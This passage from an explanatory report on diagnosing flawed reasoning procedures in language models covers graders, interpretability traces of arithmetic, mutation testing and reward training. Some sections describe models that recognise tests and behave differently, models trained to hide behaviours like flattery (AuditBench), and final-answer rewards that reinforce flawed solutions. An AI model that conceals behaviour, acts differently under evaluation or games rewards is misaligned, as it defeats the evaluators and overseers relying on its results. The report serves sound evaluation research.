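Students' explanations are incomplete too. Those from Eedi averaged 16 words. For most of the flawed cases that Gemma marked "needs clarification", the human raters couldn't name a specific misconception either. People can also follow a rule they describe badly, as many BUGGY players did.

A language model usually writes far more than a pupil, and writes it before the answer, so the text can affect the answer. The evaluator can change a step and run the model again, as Jia and Mu did, which is impossible with a pupil. But a model has learned from a huge number of textbook solutions, so it can easily write out the standard method whether or not it used that method.

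### A procedure for graders

The following steps apply to human graders and to models used as graders.

1. **Hide the answer key and cover the solution's final answer.** This makes it harder to approve a solution just because the answer matches, although a grader can still solve the problem. Hiding the key should cost little. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four models the correct answers while they looked for wrong steps, and it made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. The grader should still have a description of the expected method. When Imran and Bulathwela took the mark scheme away from Gemma, it found just as many flawed cases but wrongly flagged 25% of the sound ones instead of 18%.

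2. **Mark each step separately.** The grader should ask whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, since a step can be true and still not follow. A single mark for the whole solution loses a lot of detail. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of difficult mathematics solutions marked by people, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right.

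3. **Name the error.** A grader may reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, so Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, score the verdict and the explanation of the error separately. For diagnosis, the grader should state the suspected rule precisely enough to predict an answer to another item.

4. **Allow "cannot tell".** Gemini chose "needs clarification" for 11 of the 61 flawed cases and about 17% of the sound ones. The evaluator should treat this as a request for more evidence and not as a mild accusation.

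5. **Follow a doubtful case with a new item.** It should be an exposing item for the suspected rule.

The last step can remove most of a grader's false alarms. Gemma flagged about 451 pupils, of whom 51 had a flawed rule. Suppose each flagged pupil answered one exposing item, and that pupils with a flawed rule got it wrong 95% of the time and the others 5% of the time. About 48 pupils with a flawed rule and 20 without one would get it wrong, so 71% of the pupils still flagged would have a flawed rule. If only the signature error counted, and pupils without a flawed rule made it 0.5% of the time, the share would rise to about 96%.

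Those error rates are assumptions. Imran and Bulathwela had a model write follow-up questions for seven of the flawed cases, but no pupils have answered them yet. Following up is easier with a trained model than with a pupil, because the evaluator can give the model dozens of new questions at once.

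## Looking inside the model for the procedure

An evaluator with access to the network can inspect the calculation between question and answer as well as what the model writes, because the computer that runs the model can save every number the model computes. Inspecting the calculation is most useful when two candidate procedures give the same answers to every available item, or when the evaluator has run out of ideas about what to vary.

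A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and thousands of neurons each respond to some pattern in a token's list by adding a little to that list. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score. To answer "226 − 68 =" correctly, it has to give 158 the highest score.

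To find out what a list contains, researchers record it on many problems and train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from it, such as the last digit of the answer. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the list contains that information. The model may still not use it, just as a pupil may write down a carry and then forget to add it. So researchers also rerun the model with a neuron switched off, or with its activity replaced by its activity on another problem, and see whether the answer changes as expected. By doing this to one component after another, they can trace a path from the question to the answer.

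### A collection of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) traced which components four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, use to do arithmetic. They ran problems such as "226 − 68 =" while replacing one component's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely, or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely, the component contributed to the model's answer.

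A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network built the answer. When the researchers set everything outside this path to its average activity, the right answer's relative score was still 0.96, on a scale from 0 (every component averaged out) to 1 (the intact model). Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were needed for a high score.

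Many of these neurons follow partial rules. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get both increases, and a few more rules can give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rule types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and less on other problems.

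This differs from the school method and isn't fully reliable, since Llama3-8B gets some sums wrong. But the finding doesn't identify a flawed procedure that an evaluator could add to a bug library. The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less. That helps explain why errors happen, but an evaluator can't use it to predict which problems the model will get wrong or what it will write. The researchers also located the path using only problems the model got right, so they could have missed a component that matters only when the model fails.

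### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. Single neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute for them with 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They traced how these features influenced one another on a prompt, then tested the result by changing the original model's activity.

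On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

As described, this procedure is correct whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. It differs from the school method, but the tracing doesn't show that it is flawed. An estimate that missed by more than 5 could make the answer wrong by exactly 10, so that is a characteristic error to look for.

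The same features also work outside sums. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus the volume number. The features for adding 6 and 9 were active, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced them with features for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A fault in features like these could therefore affect tasks that don't look like arithmetic, much as one pupil's carrying fault affected both his addition and his multiplication.

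Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where the model said it had carried the one. They found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but its way of adding comes from a different process, the gradual adjustment of its weights. An evaluator who trusted the explanation would look for forgotten carries and might never check for errors of exactly 10.

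### Two algorithms with perfect scores

Two networks can answer every possible question correctly and still work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around to 0 after 58, much as a clock wraps around after 12. There are only 3,481 possible questions, so it is easy to test all of them.

Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle. Some then added the two angles, as when a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The researchers call this the Clock. Others found the midpoint between the two numbers and worked out the sum from the slice of the circle it fell in, which is the Pizza. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

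Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest when c is the right answer. But the extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks it towards zero for every c when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When the researchers kept only one of a Pizza network's six circles, it got 32.8% of the questions right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and 100% with all six.

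So each circle is a flawed procedure, but the whole network isn't. An evaluator who stopped after finding one circle would report a flaw that never affects an answer.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by checking whether the right answer's score depended on the difference between a and b. In the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle. The Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, accounted for 75%, so an explanation can fit internal data fairly well and still be false. Only about a third of the one-layer networks used circles at all, and the researchers left the others largely unexplained.

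It is also debatable whether these are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one method, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and only one candidate is in every set. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the finished networks answer every question correctly under either description.

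### From an internal finding to exposing items

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a flawed procedure and used internal evidence to decide which items would expose it. They studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write the digits of a number one at a time from left to right. This is awkward for addition because carries move from right to left. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model must already take into account that the units produce a carry, which makes the tens carry too.

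The researchers recorded each model's activity just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer and trained probes to predict all three digits from it. The probes predicted the first digit well and the tens digit less well. For the units digit, they were right less than 24% of the time in every layer, when guessing would give about 10%. This suggested that the models looked only one digit ahead. As a program, the procedure for the first digit is:

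```
from random import choice

def first_digit(a, b):
    tens = a // 10 % 10 + b // 10 % 10
    if tens == 9:
        carry = choice([0, 1])   # depends on the units
    else:
        carry = int(tens > 9)
    return a // 100 + b // 100 + carry
```

The program can go wrong only when the two tens digits add up to 9, because then the units digits determine whether there is a carry into the hundreds. For 147 + 255, it returns 3 or 4 as the hundreds digit with equal probability. Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 items for each of five situations to test this.

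| Situation | Example | First digit right, Mistral | First digit right, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occurred almost entirely where the procedure predicted them, including in the last row, where the sums involve no carrying and would look easy to a teacher. But there were too few errors, since random guessing would have made half the answers in the last two rows wrong. A preference for one guess wouldn't explain the difference, because guessing "carry" more often would lower the error rate on one row and raise it equally on the other, so the two rates would still add up to 100%. Mistral's add up to 52% and Gemma's to 33%,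 so both models must have had some information about the units. The probes had correctly indicated where to test, but the results on the test items showed that the proposed procedure was too simple.

An ordinary test could easily miss this flaw. If all digits are equally likely, the tens digits add up to 9 in a tenth of sums. At the error rates in the table, the flaw would make about 2.6% of Mistral's answers and 1.6% of Gemma's answers wrong. A random 20-item test would contain no such error 59% of the time for Mistral and 72% of the time for Gemma.

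Llama-3-8B got at least 99% of the first digits right in all five situations, but it writes three digits at a time, so these sums didn't require it to look ahead. If it also looked only one digit ahead, it should fail on longer sums such as 111,382 + 111,634. It writes 223 before 016, and the digit 3 depends on a carry that starts in the tens, two places to the right. Its accuracy on that digit did fall sharply on such sums. Exposing the same flaw in different models can therefore require different test items.

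The probes show what information was present, but Baeumel and colleagues didn't test its causal role by altering it to see whether the first digit changed.

### Limits with current models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models doing short sums, and Baeumel and colleagues didn't test whether larger models look further ahead. Researchers also describe arithmetic in similar models in different ways. Some found partial rules, others found one-digit lookahead, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), cited by Baeumel and colleagues, found that language models add with a form of the Clock. These accounts may all be partly right. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for rules people would recognise, so researchers using different categories might have described the same neurons differently.

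Tracing often fails as well. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace is incomplete, so an evaluator who finds no flaw in it can't conclude that the model's procedure is sound. Anthropic reported in 2025 that tracing a prompt took a few hours. At three hours per prompt, tracing the 100 sums in one row of the table above would take one person seven or eight working weeks, while asking the model the same sums takes minutes.

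Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, and that Anthropic's team had shifted towards work that would benefit safety sooner. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and others on the team. But the need for evidence from inside the model is growing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves graders less to check.

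Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are one of the more promising approaches. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a target model's activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used the method when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which its internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

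The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so a false description could survive if it helped the second model. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its models in use, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. An evaluator diagnosing a model can test a description like any other suggestion for the bug library.

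Another tool reads the intermediate values in a model's reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version finds these values more reliably than two earlier versions, but they call the result preliminary. On the problem about 53 apples, such a tool might show whether a model that answered 20 first computed 25 and then subtracted the five green apples.

Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In an early image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense, but with ordinary improvements to the network's design, at least 99% of them did. Even if this holds for language models, an evaluator would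 still have to work out how the neurons combine.

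## Testing whether a diagnostic set works

A diagnostic set consists of the items and the rules for turning a model's answers into a diagnosis. Before relying on one, an evaluator should check how often its diagnoses are right. This was hard with pupils because nobody knew for certain which procedure a child was using. VanLehn could only compare a program's diagnoses with those made by hand. With models, the evaluator can build a test-taker with a known flaw and see whether the set detects it.

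### Planting a known flaw

The easiest way to test a diagnostic set is to use a program from the bug library as the test-taker. The evaluator runs the program on every item, replaces a few of its answers with random slips, and checks whether the diagnosis is still correct. This tests the items and the statistics, but not a grader that reads reasoning or a tool that inspects a model's internals, because a short program has no written reasoning or neurons. Testing those requires a trained model with a planted flaw.

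Telling a model to follow a described flaw is unreliable, because Chen and colleagues found that models are poor at predicting flawed answers from a description. Training a model on the flaw can work better. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on algebra misconceptions, such as turning b(cx + d) into bcx + d. They counted a misconception as learned only if the model reproduced it on at least 90% of the problems where it applied and solved at least 90% of the other problems correctly.

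Models trained only on flawed solutions also began to make the error on unrelated problems. Mixing in correct solutions prevented this, even when they made up only a quarter of the examples. Training on wrong final answers without the steps never produced a misconception, regardless of the number of examples.

An evaluator should apply the same two checks to a planted flaw. If the flaw has spread to every kind of problem, almost any test will detect it, and the detection rate will be a poor estimate of how well the set detects flaws that appear only under narrow conditions.

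The evaluator also needs matching models without the flaw. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes image classifiers that learned to depend on a small marker in the image. Adding the marker changed 33.5% of their predictions and 1.2% of the predictions of matching models without the flaw. A rule that treated any change as proof of the flaw would have flagged the sound models too.

### Finding flaws without accusing sound models

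Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured both kinds of mistake. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could see their predictions but not their internals, and didn't know which models had planted flaws.

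It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found 23 of 24 flaws and missed only the smallest reversal. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. The researchers could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of these failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the reports that failed described something real but small, while 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model.

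The planted flaw was nearly always the first problem on the list, so someone who knew that a model was flawed could have read only the first entry. But an evaluator doesn't know in advance which models are flawed, and the lists for clean models also reported problems. In 11 of the 21 runs on clean models, the researchers couldn't find the first listed problem in the model.

Liu and Yang wrote a script to search for these three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well either would detect a kind of flaw that wasn't specified in advance.

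Finding planted behaviour in language models has been harder. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had the tested model continue many varied pieces of text.

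The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but much less often on models trained on examples of it. An evaluator should therefore plant each flaw in more than one way. AuditBench can't measure false accusations, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent has to make ten guesses each time.

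A false-alarm rate also needs a careful definition, because it depends on which clean cases are counted. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports a method that found 79% of planted shortcuts and raised no false alarms on unmodified datasets. In datasets where one category had a shortcut, however, it correctly cleared only 83% of the other categories. Such a method is better at detecting whether a dataset has a shortcut than at locating it.

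Detecting an error and naming its cause also need to be scored separately. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested language models on pupils' mistakes. Mistral-7B was best at detecting mistakes but worst at choosing the misconception behind them from a list of 55, getting at most 25.5% right. Qwen3.5-9B was only moderately good at detection but identified the right misconception 54.5% of the time.

Many validation studies include too few sound models to support a strong claim. If a set flags none of eight sound models as flawed, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 sound models with none flagged, the same number as for clean answers to exposing items.

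### Coincidental correctness and mutation scores

In software testing, a problem similar to the false correct is called coincidental correctness, which occurs when a program runs faulty code and still produces the right output. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, describe a program that should find the middle value of three numbers. In one branch it returns the second number instead of the first. For 3, 3, 5 it correctly returns 3, because the first two numbers are equal. For 2, 1, 3 it returns 1 instead of 2.

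They also distinguish a stronger form, in which the fault makes some intermediate value wrong but a later step hides it. For example, a student might change the wrong sign in 7 − 8 and then cancel the error with a flawed sign rule. Across 395 real faults in Java programs, Abou Assi and colleagues found 38 times as many tests with this stronger form as failing tests.

In those tests, the program usually ran more steps between the fault and the output, including more operations that discard information. An item can hide a flaw in the same way. The answer to "Is 53 − 28 less than 40?" is yes whether the model calculates 25 or 35. Asking for the number, or for an intermediate result, exposes the flaw.

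Mutation testing, which runs a set of tests on faulty copies of a program, measures how many such faults the tests would notice. Each copy, called a mutant, has one small change, and a test kills it by getting a different output from it than from the original. The mutation score is

mutants killed / mutants that can give a different output.

Here is a program for column subtraction.

```
def subtract(columns):    # (top, bottom) digits, units first
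    answer, borrow = "", 0
    for top, bottom in columns:
        top = top - borrow
        borrow = 0
        if top < bottom:
            top = top + 10
            borrow = 1
        answer = str(top - bottom) + answer
    return answer
```

The table shows the answers of four mutants, with wrong answers in bold.

| Mutant | 586 − 243 | 853 − 428 | 503 − 145 | 768 − 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
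| None (correct program) | 343 | 425 | 358 | 403 |
| Delete `top = top - borrow` | 343 | **435** | **468** | 403 |
| Delete `borrow = 0` inside the loop | 343 | **325** | 358 | 403 |
| Change `top - borrow` to `abs(top - borrow)` | 343 | 425 | **378** | 403 |
| Change `<` to `<=` | 343 | 425 | 358 | **3103** |

The first item alone has a mutation score of 0 out of 4. Adding the second raises the score to 2, the third to 3, and the fourth to 4. A fifth mutant, which computes `(top - bottom) % 10`, doesn't count toward the score because that difference is always a single digit, so no item could expose the change.

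A full score doesn't mean the items catch every flaw. All four have positive answers, so a model that drops minus signs would still pass.

### Two assumptions behind the score

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) sets out two assumptions that would make a high score meaningful. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a faulty program is usually close to a correct one. The coupling effect is that tests which catch the simple mutants will also catch more complicated faults. For example, the smaller-from-larger bug changes several lines of the program above, but 853 − 428 still exposes it, because the buggy program returns 435 instead of 425.

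Evidence for coupling is fairly good. Budd and colleagues proved it for a simple class of programs in which each rule leads to its own set of actions, and gave a counterexample in which rules share actions. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied 1,502 serious bugs that developers at Google had fixed. For 1,043 of them, about 70%, mutation testing of the buggy code would have pointed to a gap in the tests, because at least one mutant passed all the old tests but failed a test that came with the fix.

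The other 30% should concern anyone testing a trained model. In a sample of 50, the researchers found 23 bugs that no obvious type of mutation could imitate. They concluded that mutation testing helps to check whether a program carries out an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the right one.

The competent programmer hypothesis has weaker support. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, took 471 files that developers had changed to fix bugs and tried to recreate the bugs with mutations. A popular tool's standard mutations recreated 14 exactly, and a larger set recreated 27. Stein and colleagues still think the hypothesis is probably true, because they attribute most failures to missing types of mutation, such as adding a new instruction, rather than to the bugs' complexity.

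Mutation testing assumes a competent programmer, whose mistakes are small departures from a correct program, but this assumption doesn't carry over to neural networks. Most pupils' bugs may be small changes to the correct rules, but a network that judges a string by its first bracket isn't making a small error in the nesting rule. A mutation score therefore measures only how well the items cover a particular list of flaws, and planted flaws from other sources should supplement it. Gaps in a set of tests do even more harm when developers use the set as a training reward.

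### Whether results predict failure on new problems

A diagnostic set can find every planted flaw and still poorly predict how a model will do after a distribution shift. Older evidence shows that ordinary test scores aren't enough to predict this either. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 scored about the same on the ordinary test, but not on HANS, the set of items that expose shortcuts.

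| Items | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The second sentence doesn't follow from the first in any of these examples. An evaluator who tested one copy and released another could have been badly wrong about the first two types of sentence, so evaluators have to diagnose the exact model that users will get.

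Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't have been a sensible way around this. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), researchers trained the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The 15% of copies that scored best on one ordinary test averaged only 0.09 percentage points higher than the rest on a second ordinary test. Small differences between copies hardly carry over from one test to another, even without a shift.

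The weights of the 100 copies showed signs of the difference. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), researchers later sorted the copies by how their weights were related and got essentially the same two groups as sorting them by whether they relied on word overlap.

Image models showed the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes 50 models that differed only in their random starting point. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. In the same paper, ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test.

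A model's score on ordinary photographs didn't reliably predict its score on damaged ones, and its score on one kind of damage didn't reliably predict its score on another. So a diagnostic set that predicts performance well under one distribution shift may be useless for a different one.

These models are years old, but Li and colleagues' bracket networks split in a similar way in 2025. In the 2026 stroke study, Liu and Yang asked a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, to list unexpected relationships in the clean models and estimate the probability that each would hold for patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% of 601 relationships held, compared with 6% of random pairs.

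GPT-6 Astra's probabilities only weakly separated the relationships that held from those that didn't. In a random pair with one of each, the relationship that held had the higher probability about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-6 Astra had described the prediction models accurately, but much of what those models contained was noise. This tests predictions about patients more than predictions about a model's errors, but it shows that an accurate description of a model isn't necessarily a good forecast.

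An evaluator can test a diagnosis directly by writing down a forecast of the model's error rate before seeing the new data. Suppose the diagnostic set indicates that a model uses a flawed procedure for borrowing from zero 30% of the time. The model should then get about 1.4% of random three-digit subtractions wrong, because 4.5% of them expose the flaw. It should get 27% wrong for the till that gives change from five-dollar notes, where 90% of subtractions expose the flaw.

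The evaluator then gives the model 200 new till sums. If the diagnosis is right, the model should make about 54 errors, each a dollar too high, and random variation should usually keep the count between 42 and 66. At the ordinary error rate, it would make about three. If the model makes 20 errors, or 54 errors of many different sizes, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete.

### What no test before release can settle

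Sometimes the evidence that would decide a case doesn't exist before release. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, give the example of a hospital that wants to let an AI agent issue temporary passes for exporting patient records. In one version, every pass expires before the next shift. In the other, a separate program keeps renewing some of the passes, and a later change sends more records from a small group of patients through them. The evidence available before release is identical in both versions.

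Any method that uses only those records must treat the two cases alike. Suppose it approves the system with probability p, rejects it with probability q and declines to decide with probability r. Approval is wrong in the harmful case and rejection is wrong in the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two error rates is at least

(1 − r) / 2.

A method that declines to decide 20% of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the cases. More analysis of the same records can't lower that minimum, just as adding more items can't distinguish two procedures that give the same answers on all of them.

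Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs in simulation, and nine decision rules made the same decisions for both members of every pair. They designed the pairs to have this property, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are in practice.

Outcomes after release can separate the pairs. The researchers' monitoring method counts harmful outcomes in each group of people and puts a margin of error around the observed rate. It approves the system if the top of every group's range is at or below 15%, stops it if the bottom of any range is above 15%, and otherwise keeps watching. After n outcomes in a group, the margin is

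√( ln(2G·n(n + 1)/α) / 2n ),

where G is the number of groups and α is the accepted chance of error, here 5%. The margin allows for the fact that the method checks the results again after every outcome.

On the 272 pairs, the method had approved no safe systems by 1,000 observations but had decided every case correctly by 5,000. In a harder series of tests, it became reliable within 20,000 observations in only 4 of 18 settings. It needs this much data because, under the formula, the margin has to shrink to 10 percentage points before the method can approve a system with two groups and an observed harm rate of 5%. This takes about 900 outcomes in each group, so if one group makes up 2% of users, the evaluator has to wait for about 45,000 users. If the observed rate is 10%, each group needs about 4,200 outcomes.

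The method also assumes that the harm rate stays constant and that missing reports are unrelated to harm. Someone has to use the system while the evidence is still being gathered, so it makes sense to start with uses in which a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

### Leaked items and models that recognise a test

A language model can train on an entire set of test items with its answers, which can inflate its scores. Evaluators can create this problem deliberately too. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025), researchers trained models on leaked test items, then altered the activity of neurons they had linked to the inflated scores, which returned the scores to a normal level. An evaluator without access to the model's internals can compare its scores on old items with its scores on newly written ones of equal difficulty.

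Changing only the numbers in an old template does little to make a question new to the model, because training on the template can help with every version, as it did with the questions about Alice. A diagnostic set therefore needs some templates that its authors keep private, and a few written after the model's training has ended. Even these can't show whether the model would have found the right procedure without training on similar items.

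A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with users. Pupils usually know when they are being tested, but knowing this doesn't give them a rule for borrowing that they lack. A language model may have both a sound and a flawed procedure available, and may use the sound one, or check its work, more often on questions that look like a test.

Recent models can recognise a test without saying so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6, but recognition alone doesn't prove that a model behaves differently during tests. An evaluator can look for a difference by putting the same problem in two settings, such as 503 − 145 as a bare question and as a refund calculation in a long customer email.

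Both settings also need a control question such as 586 − 243, because a long email may cause extra slips. Suppose the model gets the control right 98% of the time in both settings, but makes the signature error on 2% of the bare questions and 20% of the emails. The flaw then depends on the setting, and testing only with bare questions would greatly underestimate it. One possible reason is that the model recognizes the bare questions as a test, but the email might also trigger the flawed procedure in some other way.

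Fresh items don't solve this problem, since a new question can look as much like a test as an old one. Realistic settings help more, but equal error rates in realistic and artificial settings could mean that the model recognised neither as a test or recognised both. Real requests from users, with private details removed, are harder to tell apart from normal use. The evaluator can replay them before release and compare the results with a sample of the model's answers after release. That comparison can reveal a difference in behaviour even if nobody knows whether the model recognised the replayed requests as a test, but only after users have started to rely on its answers.

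## How training keeps or removes flawed procedures

A developer who finds a flawed procedure in a model will usually try to remove it with more training. Whether that works depends on what the new training rewards. The model's earlier training may be why the flaw survived.

Much of the training that makes language models good at mathematics and programming uses a final-answer reward, which depends only on whether the final output passes a check. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several solutions to the same problem. A checker compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs each program on a set of tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then gives each solution the score

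A = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

and shifts the weights to make solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 853 − 428. Four use the correct procedure, two use one that mishandles borrowing from zero, and two contain slips. This problem has no zero to borrow from, so the first six attempts all reach 425. Those six score +0.58 each, and the two with slips score −1.73 each. Training therefore strengthens the flawed procedure as much per attempt as the correct one. On 503 − 145, with the same mix of attempts, the four that use the correct procedure would score +1 each and the other four −1 each.

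If f is the share of training problems on which a flawed procedure gives a false correct, and p is the share that expose it, then without slips

average reward of the flawed procedure = f = 1 − p.

When p is zero, the flawed procedure earns full reward. Pupils whose textbooks introduced borrowing only with two-column problems could keep a faulty rule for the same reason.

A flawed procedure can earn more reward than the correct one if it is simpler. Suppose a model comparing decimals slips on 1% of problems when it uses the "longer is larger" rule and on 3% when it uses the correct method, which has more steps. The developer starts with 1,000 pairs of decimals of equal length, where the rule works, and adds pairs like 0.6 and 0.45, where it fails.

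| Exposing items added | Average reward, shortcut | Average reward, correct method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The correct method earns more only after the developer has added 21 exposing items.

Problems that expose a flawed procedure may change little if they are rare, because GRPO learns only from differences in score between attempts at the same problem. Suppose a training run uses 32,000 problems with four attempts at each, one problem in 1,000 exposes the flaw, and the model initially uses the correct procedure 1% of the time. About 32 problems will expose the flaw, but only one or two of them will have a correct attempt. On the rest, all four attempts fail and score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. If one problem in ten exposed the flaw, about 126 problems would have at least one correct attempt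 at the initial 1% rate, and that number would grow as the model used the correct procedure more often.

Reward cannot strengthen the correct procedure if the model never uses it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that a trait cannot become more or less common if it appears in no output. In its simulation, a trait that the reward never measured still became more common when it tended to occur in high-reward outputs. A flawed procedure could spread the same way if it happened to accompany something useful, such as a clear layout.

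### Flawed solutions that earn full reward

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often training rewards bad reasoning. They counted a solution as flawed if its final answer was right but at least one step was logically invalid, and used the language model Qwen3-32B to find such steps. In three models, 20% to 40% of the solutions with correct answers to a set of mathematics problems were flawed. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding correct final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its solutions with correct answers stayed at about 30%.

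A reward that treats sound and flawed solutions alike would be expected to have this effect, since it makes both more common as wrong answers decline, without changing the ratio between them. But many of these flaws were guesses or skipped steps, so the 30% is not the share of solutions that used a systematic flawed procedure.

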